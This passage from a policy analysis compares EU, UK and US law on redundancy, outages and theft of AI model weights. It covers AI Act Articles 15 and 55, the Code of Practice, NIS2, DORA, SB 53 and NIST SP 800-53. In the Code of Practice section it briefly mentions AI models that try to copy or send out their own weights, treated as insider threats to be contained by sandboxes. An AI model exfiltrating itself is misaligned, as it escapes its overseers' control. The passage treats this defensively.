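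The required level of robustness is also open to interpretation, because Article 15(1) says only that it must be "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat "as resilient as possible" as the more specific rule. Providers still have to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave an acceptable amount of risk. Nolte and colleagues also argue that providers must assess each component individually, since some may fail, and then combine the results. A fault tree would suit this, because it also shows when two components depend on a third.

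Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues take this to include denial-of-service attacks and the theft of model weights. They consider the standard slightly lower than the one for accidental faults, because the Act requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks but "as resilient as possible" to faults. One possible reason is that a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors.

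Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks, mentions only technical solutions, whereas the paragraph on faults also requires organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attackers. Two-person approval and separation of duties are largely organisational, so a provider could argue that Article 15(5) does not require them. It could also argue that an employee who abuses valid access is not an "unauthorised third party".

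### Who has to comply

A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud supplier that only rents out machines is normally not the provider of the models that run on them.

The Act's cybersecurity duty for general-purpose models applies only to those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the Commission can include models below that threshold. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

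Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this threshold does not account for inference. The presumption therefore does not depend on how many people would suffer from an outage. A smaller model that many hospitals rely on could escape the duty, while a larger model with few users would be subject to it.

Many high-risk systems rely on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, of a recruitment system that uses an outside model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the recruitment system is the downstream provider and is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. If the model's developer also provides the recruitment system, it has the duties of both a model provider and a high-risk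 system provider.

| Service | Duty to withstand accidental faults | Duty to withstand attacks |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot on a model with systemic risk | None | Model provider, under Article 55 |
| General chatbot on a model without systemic risk | None | None |
| Recruitment tool built on another company's model with systemic risk | Tool provider, under Article 15 | Tool provider under Article 15, model provider under Article 55 |
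| Recruitment tool from the developer of such a model | Developer, under Article 15 | Developer, under both articles |

The table covers only the AI Act, and it follows Nolte and colleagues' view that Article 55 creates no duty to withstand accidental faults.

The downstream provider's most obvious single point of failure for availability may be the model's API, which it doesn't control. It can connect a second model or prepare staff to take over, but it can't see whether the first model's replicas share a power feed. Punzi and colleagues warn that gaps in the information from model developers can prevent downstream providers from proving that they comply. Their warning is about compliance in general, but it also applies to redundancy.

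The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models only partly closes this gap. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to give downstream providers documentation, normally within 14 days of a request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what the documentation covers, including the model's architecture, training data, energy use and software dependencies. The list does not include failover, spare capacity or the locations of replicas, so a downstream provider would have to negotiate for those details in its contract.

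### Does Article 55 require redundancy?

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Whether this requires them to remove single points of failure depends largely on whether "cybersecurity" includes keeping a service running after an accident, and the Act does not define the term.

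The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 supports a broad reading. It defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. A cyber threat is any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt such systems, and Nolte and colleagues stress that this includes unintentional causes. The lightning strike that led to the cooling failure in West US 2 would qualify. The mention of physical infrastructure also fits this reading, since a model needs power and cooling equipment to stay available.

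Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. Nolte and colleagues see this as a sign that the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity applies to the AI Act. But Article 42(2) concerns only high-risk systems, so it offers less support for a broad reading of Article 55.

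The explanatory text suggests a narrower duty. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, providers should consider accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The recital lists servers among the things to secure against these dangers, but does not mention power failures, faulty updates or spare capacity.

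Nolte and colleagues also find that the AI Act splits the older concept of cybersecurity in two. For high-risk systems, accidental causes fall under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. The Act has no robustness requirement for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. They suggest that this omission may result from difficult political negotiations, because the first draft of the Act did not cover these models. Their examples of accidental causes are noisy or unfamiliar data, but the same reasoning would exclude a failed cooling system from cybersecurity.

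| Event | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A power failure stops the model | Covered | Not covered |
| A denial-of-service attack stops the model | Covered | Probably covered, as a cyberattack |
| An engineer publishes the weights by mistake | Covered | Covered |
| A thief copies the weights with one stolen credential | Covered | Covered |

Recitals are not strictly binding, so Recital 115 can't settle the question alone. It also covers accidental model leakage, which shows that Article 55 is not limited to deliberate acts, but a leak exposes the weights without interrupting the service. The structure of the Act is better evidence for the narrow reading. If "cybersecurity" already covered every accidental disruption, Article 15 would hardly need a separate paragraph on robustness. The Act also mentions redundancy for high-risk systems, so the legislators could have mentioned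 it in Article 55 too.

Article 55(1)(d) probably doesn't require providers to remove single points of failure that threaten only availability and that only an accident could trigger. If a provider served a model from one well-guarded building, a fire there would not in itself put the provider in breach. This reasoning doesn't extend to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, for example by overloading the only login database.

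How much protection the Act requires against security SPOFs depends largely on the word "adequate". Nolte and colleagues consider whether it sets a lower standard than "appropriate", the term in Article 15. They note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, which suggests that the standards are equal. Under either reading, a provider could hardly call its protection adequate if one stolen password were enough to copy a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But the Act does not prescribe a particular safeguard.

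### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives more detail. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on models with systemic risk. In Commitment 6 of that chapter, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. The Code mentions physical infrastructure but not loss of service.

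An exemption confirms that Commitment 6 is not about availability. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but an outage might still affect millions of people who depend on it.

Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups not working for a state. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy their own weights. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. That is close to the attackers in RAND's SL3, and far weaker than the state attackers in the draft SL5 Standard. A signatory must also name any other attackers it expects, which could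 include states.

Appendix 4 lists the minimum security measures. A signatory may replace a measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. Several measures remove a security SPOF, although each leaves something else that an attacker could use.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | What is no longer enough to steal the weights | What may still be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password | An account that can reset other people's logins |
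| Encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a security chip | A stolen disk | Control of a machine that may decrypt the weights |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | Control of the host machine's operating system | A flaw in the chip or the approved program |
| Sandboxes that isolate a running model | A model's attempt to send out its own weights | A flaw in the sandbox |

Other measures make a failure less likely or less harmful without removing the SPOF. They include background checks, employee integrity tests, limits on output and fewer people with direct access to the weights. If any one authorised person can copy the weights, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each person, reducing the group from 200 to 20 cuts the chance of theft from about 87% to 18%. Appendix 4 omits two-person approval, which would cut that chance much further, as well as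 k-of-n control, separation of duties and the use of several suppliers.

A signatory may still need these safeguards. The Appendix 4 measures are a minimum, and its protections as a whole must meet the Security Goal, which must cover insiders. The signatory must also explain how it meets that goal to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. It would struggle to do so if one dishonest administrator could copy the weights unnoticed. The Code therefore comes close to requiring providers to remove single points of failure in protecting the weights of the most capable models, though they can choose how.

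Appendix 4 does much less for availability. Its last item requires a security team that can respond to breaches and recover from them, for example by rebuilding a server that an intruder has altered. The appendix doesn't require replicas, failover, spare capacity or a second site. Because it requires a register of every device and location that stores the weights, a provider that adds a site to prevent outages also has another location to record and protect.

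The Code affects redundancy more directly when a safety filter fails. Signatories must judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, leaving a margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates its safeguards. A provider whose filter fails open must therefore account for the time the model runs unfiltered. Its report to the AI Office must also describe any differences in safeguards between versions of the model, which could include a fallback version with weaker protection. The provider can avoid running the model unfiltered by keeping a spare filter, or by failing closed and accepting the outage.

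Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code sets out extensive cybersecurity measures and protection against misuse, whereas the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and can demonstrate compliance another way. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a provider meets the Act's requirements. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request.

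### When an outage is a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The Code's deadlines for the first report run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Result of the incident | First report within | How an outage might be connected |
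|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A power company's control software loses its model, and equipment is destroyed |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Attackers break into the control plane and shut down the service |
| Death of a person | 10 days | A hospital's triage tool stops, and a patient goes untreated |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | A factory's monitoring tool stops and misses a chemical leak |

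An outage is reportable only if it leads to one of these results, no matter how many people it affects. The same test applies to the failures of Grok, Claude and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026, which ended within hours. Disruption of critical infrastructure must also be irreversible, which excludes most outages. But the provider must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if the service never stops and no customer notices.

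It is also unclear whether a model is "involved" in harm that occurs because it was unavailable. The Code includes indirect causes, so the hospital example could qualify. But it also asks for an analysis of the model outputs that led to the incident, and an offline model produces none. This suggests that the Code was written mainly with harm from a model's actions in mind. A cautious provider would report a death linked to an outage anyway, since the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

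After the first report, the provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the provider must send a final report that analyses the root cause. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

### Dates and missing standards

Article 55 already applies, but Article 15 does not.

| Date | What applies |
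|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems embedded in products, such as medical devices |

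With its new powers, the Commission can demand information about a model, request access to it or order its recall. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records its formal adoption on 29 June. (The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, which can't be right because Parliament had not yet voted.)

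According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Office is generally responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the model it is based on, but national authorities remain in charge in some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which would define what robustness and cybersecurity mean in practice for providers. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

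The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is one of those still in development. The standards bodies sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members in May 2026. Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute. The final version could follow fairly quickly, because for now the bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the response to the draft is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then leave any comments for the next version, so a gap that reviewers had noticed could remain in the first one.

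Even the finished standard may barely address the failures that have disrupted AI services. The project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* limits the standard to cybersecurity specific to AI systems and excludes "conventional cybersecurity". The standard would probably cover poisoned training data, but not a stolen cloud password or an overloaded login database. It is also meant mainly for high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so their providers still had no harmonised standard for the "adequate" protection that Article 55 requires.

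## Duties under network-security, financial and US law

Stolen passwords and overloaded databases fall under laws on network security and the resilience of financial services. Most of these laws don't mention AI. Their premise is that components will fail, so companies must be able to keep important services running or restore them quickly.

### Trustworthy systems and resilient services

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) divides the rules for AI in regulated companies into two groups. Trustworthy-AI rules, such as the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, apply to a model or AI system and aim to make it safe, fair and transparent. They mainly require suppliers to document their products. Operational-resilience rules apply to a service that customers use, such as card payments, and define failure as an intolerable interruption to that service. They require companies to work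 out how far they depend on each supplier.

Shelby argues that a company can meet every trustworthy-AI requirement and still be "wholly exposed" to a loss of service. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool is accurate, fair and well documented, but relies on one outside company's model. The AI Act treats the tool as high-risk, but if the model goes offline, the tool can still comply by stopping safely and passing applications to staff. If the bank no longer employs enough people to assess loans by hand, lending stops, and the bank may breach its resilience duties.

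The claim therefore holds, although "wholly" is too strong because, where stopping would be dangerous, the AI Act can in practice require a spare, which would also help the service continue. Shelby also relies on hypothetical firms and doesn't estimate how many real ones are in this position. He does cite a UK survey from November 2024 in which about three quarters of financial firms already used AI.

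Resilience rules can also miss faults that make a service less accurate without stopping it. UK financial firms set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they will accept, for each important service, often as a length of time. The faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for six weeks in 2025 would not have breached a tolerance of two hours' downtime, because the service never stopped. Shelby recommends setting tolerances for correctness as well, and regularly running test questions to detect a decline. He accepts that this is harder when the model belongs to another company, which may change it without notice.

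Network-security law covers theft of model weights as a loss of confidentiality. The theft fits neither of Shelby's ideas of failure, because the service continues and the model behaves as before.

### What NIS2 requires

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, is the main EU law on network security. It applies to medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, and to some smaller ones. Article 21 requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their network and information systems. In deciding what is proportionate, they consider the cost, the state of the art and the harm an incident could do to society.

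Article 21 of NIS2 takes an all-hazards approach, covering accidents as well as attacks. The directive defines the security of network and information systems as their ability to resist any event that may compromise availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. A covered company therefore clearly has to plan for a failed cooling system under NIS2, though it is disputed whether "cybersecurity" in the AI Act extends to such a failure.

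Every covered company must have measures for business continuity, supplier security and access control, among others. Its management body must approve and oversee them, and can be liable for breaches. The directive requires national incident-response teams to avoid single points of failure in their communication channels, but Article 21, which lists the measures for companies, doesn't use the term.

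The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed rules for digital companies, including providers of cloud services, data centres and search engines. Their risk assessments must identify single points of failure. In exceptional cases, a company may accept the risk from a single point of failure rather than remove it, but it must document its reasons, and its managers or other accountable staff must accept the remaining risk.

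However, some redundancy is compulsory. The table lists the main requirements in the regulation's annex, how firmly each is worded, and examples of how each might apply to an AI provider.

| Requirement | How firm it is | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies outside the main network and far enough away to survive a disaster there | Compulsory | An encrypted copy of the weights in a distant vault |
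| At least partial redundancy of systems, facilities, staff and communication channels | Compulsory, but the amount depends on the risk assessment | A standby login database, or a second engineer who can approve repairs |
| Redundant monitoring and logging | Compulsory | A spare for the system that records who reads the weights |
| Separation of duties in access rights | Compulsory | Different people read the weights and manage the access log |
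| Redundant power, cooling and other utilities | The company must consider it, where appropriate | A second grid connection |
| Ability to use several suppliers | A factor in choosing suppliers, where applicable | A second cloud supplier |

The regulation doesn't define "partial redundancy". A provider with a standby for its login database might comply even if losing one region would stop its service, as long as its risk assessment justified that choice. Companies must also test their backups and spares regularly, so the law requires some form of failover drill.

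The regulation also requires access controls on backups, but the annex doesn't mention two-person approval or k-of-n control. One administrator could therefore remain a single point of failure for the security of the weights, unless the company ruled that out in its own risk assessment.

### Reporting outages and thefts

Under NIS2, an outage can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. Under the implementing regulation, a cloud outage is reportable if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Reduced availability is also reportable if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

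If OpenAI's API counted as a cloud service, the four-minute routing failure of 4 December 2024 would have been too short to report on this basis. The outage a week later, which lasted more than four hours, would very probably have qualified. Scheduled maintenance doesn't count, but an unexpected failure during maintenance could.

A company must also report an incident that has caused, or could cause, the theft of its trade secrets. Model weights should qualify as trade secrets if the company keeps them secret, protects them reasonably and gains commercial value from their secrecy. An intruder who obtained a credential for the weights could trigger this duty before copying anything.

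The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For the theft of model weights, the first deadline is four days earlier than under the AI Act's Code of Practice.

### When NIS2 covers an AI provider

NIS2 has no category for AI providers, so a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has these duties only if its services fit another category, most likely cloud computing. Bird & Bird's *NIS2 Directive* (2024) lists cloud computing among the sectors of high criticality. The directive defines a cloud service as one that offers on-demand administration, broad remote access, and computing resources that many customers can share and that scale with demand.

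An AI provider's API has most of these features. Customers reach it over the internet, many of them share the same accelerators, and the provider can add replicas as traffic grows. According to the directive's explanatory text, computing resources include software and applications, and cloud computing includes software as a service.

On-demand administration is the weakest part of the case. The explanatory text describes it as a customer's ability to obtain resources such as server time without help from the provider's staff. A business that reserves processing capacity through a web page does something very similar. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is arguably buying an answer rather than administering anything. The API therefore fits the definition more clearly than the chatbot does, even if both run on the same machines.

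The NIS2 directive covers companies that provide data-centre services, but its explanatory text excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI company that rents space in its data centre to a competitor could lose that exclusion. So could a group that puts its data centres in a separate subsidiary, because the owner and the user are then different legal entities. The subsidiary may look too small for NIS2 to apply, but Hogan Lovells points out that the size test can include the whole group's staff and turnover.

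A chatbot that searches the web might also count as an online search engine. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a forum post about the UK's older network-security rules, makes this argument for several AI services. It excludes Claude, which could not browse the web at the time but now can. The argument is also plausible under EU law, whose definition of a search engine covers results in any format. But it fits a chatbot with web search better than an API that only returns a model's text.

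A covered cloud or search provider must appoint a representative in the EU if it has no establishment there. If it fails to appoint one, any member state where it offers services can take legal action against it.

Enforcement depends partly on national law, because member states have to implement the directive. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* reports that some had not done so by early 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026 that would narrow the directive's scope but leave the main security duties largely intact. According to heise online's *Cybersecurity*, the proposal doesn't change the treatment of cloud and data-centre services, so the uncertainty about AI providers would remain.

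### Banks and their AI suppliers

Since January 2025, financial companies in the EU have followed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's security and reporting rules. Article 12 requires all but the smallest companies to maintain redundant computing capacity. Before signing a contract for an important function, companies must assess under Article 29 whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it elsewhere. Article 28 requires them to plan how they would leave a supplier of an important function.

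UK financial regulators require a bank to identify its important services, map the people and technology behind each, and set impact tolerances for them. The bank must be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, which could include the loss of an AI supplier.

Shelby proposes classifying each AI component by how critical it is and how easily the bank could manage without it. A component is *substitutable* if another model could replace it, *degradable* if staff or simpler software could take over, and *irreducible* if the service would stop without it, which makes it a single point of failure for availability.

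In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with an AI model. The model is degradable if the bank keeps the old rules up to date, but becomes irreducible if the bank discards them, even though the model hasn't changed. Another bank has an AI assistant for customer questions and a contact centre that can take over, but each round of staff cuts weakens that backup. Shelby therefore treats a fallback as genuine only if the bank pays for it, staffs it and practises using it.

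The bank passes some of these duties on to the AI supplier by contract. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists what the contracts must cover, including incident notification, disaster recovery, inspection rights, subcontractors and the return of data. If the AI service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in realistic attack tests.

These contract terms can give a bank details that the AI Act's documentation leaves out, such as where replicas run. A small bank may still struggle to inspect a very large supplier. The exit plan also needs a tested alternative, because a customised model may not run on a competitor's software, whatever the contract says.

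On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a statement on risks from frontier AI models. The statement imposes no new legal duties on AI suppliers, but Mondaq expects their financial-sector customers to scrutinize them more closely.

Figures for 2025 suggest that accidents deserve at least as much of this scrutiny as attacks. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* counts 3,383 major incidents, of which about 51% were system failures and 10% were related to cybersecurity. About 29%, or nearly a thousand, began with an outside supplier. But the figures measure how often incidents happen, and one attack can do more damage than many brief outages. They are also little help in judging the risk of weight theft, which would mostly affect AI companies.

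### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Each bank has records of only its own contracts, so if a hundred banks choose the same company as their backup, none of them can see the shared dependency. DORA deals with this by letting the supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical to the whole sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began by collecting the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts.

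On 18 November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* lists them all, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and the data-centre company Equinix. Supervisors can inspect these companies, recommend changes and require plans to correct problems. In serious cases, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of a service. The threat is powerful, but carrying it out could cause the kind of disruption DORA is meant to prevent.

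No specialist AI company was on the list in early December 2026. According to Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026), Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria. Patricia Dunne of the Irish central bank said everyone in the field expected an AI company to join eventually.

For now, how a bank buys a model affects who supervises the supplier. Two banks may depend on the same Claude model, but the one that uses it through AWS has a contract with a designated company, while the one that buys directly from Anthropic doesn't.

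The UK has a similar system. The Treasury designated its first four critical third parties with effect from 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They are the AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies that serve the UK market, and the EU's list includes companies from the same four groups. The oversight covers only the systemic services they provide to finance, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. The Treasury can designate more companies, including AI providers.

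Regulators may also create new conflicts between security and availability. Portfolio reports that Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the French central bank, suggested compulsory deadlines for installing security updates because AI is finding software flaws faster. Such deadlines would leave less time for staged rollouts. The more flexible NIS2 implementing regulation requires companies to test updates and then install them within a reasonable time, but lets them skip an update if they document why it would do more harm than good.

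### The UK's network-security rules

Outside finance, the UK still uses its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which implemented the EU directive that NIS2 later replaced. They cover cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces, so whether they apply to an AI provider is as uncertain as it is under NIS2. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS* finds a stronger case that they apply to OpenAI than to Anthropic, whose API would have to count as a cloud service.

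The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in early 2026, would amend these regulations. Chambers' *Digital explainer EU UK changing expectations* describes three changes that could affect AI companies: coverage of data-centre services, a new definition of cloud computing, and a power for regulators to designate critical suppliers. Designation could bring an AI provider under the regulations without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot is a cloud service or a search engine. It would also apply beyond finance, for example to a supplier that many hospitals depend on.

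### Weights and federal systems in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

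"Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the public can't download, so it should include the weights of a model that customers use through an API. SB 53 requires a company to describe its protections but sets no minimum level for them. A company that published a weak plan and followed it might comply, although customers and critics could at least see the weakness. The law doesn't require companies to use two-person approval or to keep a service running.

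Its reporting duty is also narrower than the EU's. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is much more specific about redundancy. Its contingency-planning controls include a recovery plan, regular tests, backups, and alternative sites for storage and processing. One of them, CP-8(2), calls for alternative telecommunications services that are less likely to share a single point of failure with the main ones.

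The controls an organisation needs depend on the harm a failure could cause. Low-impact systems need a plan and backups, while moderate- and high-impact systems also need alternative sites and telecommunications. The catalogue includes two-person approval, under the name "dual authorization", but none of the three standard sets of controls requires it, so an agency has to choose to add it.

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, except for national security systems. It applies to a private AI company only indirectly, mainly when it sells cloud services to an agency. A provider could therefore serve the American public from a single building without breaching SB 53 or SP 800-53. If it sold the same model to an agency for a moderate-impact system, it would normally need a second site, which might benefit its other customers too.

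### The instruments compared

None of these instruments both clearly applies to AI developers and imposes duties on redundancy as well as the theft of weights. NIS2 comes closest, but only if the provider fits one of its categories.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it name redundancy? | Does it cover theft of weights? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and its implementing regulation | Companies in listed sectors, including cloud services and data centres; AI providers only if they fit a category | Yes, at least partial redundancy for the digital companies covered by the regulation | Yes, as a loss of confidentiality; theft of trade secrets is reportable | National authorities |
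| DORA | EU financial companies, and suppliers designated as critical | Yes, for financial companies | Not specifically | National financial supervisors; the European Supervisory Authorities for critical suppliers |
| UK operational-resilience rules | UK financial firms | No, but firms must stay within their impact tolerances | No | Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority |
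| UK critical-third-party rules | Designated suppliers, so far four cloud companies | No set amount | Not specifically | The same two regulators and the Bank of England |
| UK network-security regulations of 2018 | Essential services, cloud services, search engines and marketplaces; the bill would add data centres and critical suppliers | They name business continuity | Not specifically | Sector regulators; the Information Commissioner for digital services |
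| SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | California's attorney general |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and suppliers through contracts | Yes, including alternative sites | Only as part of protecting information in general | Each agency, under White House oversight |
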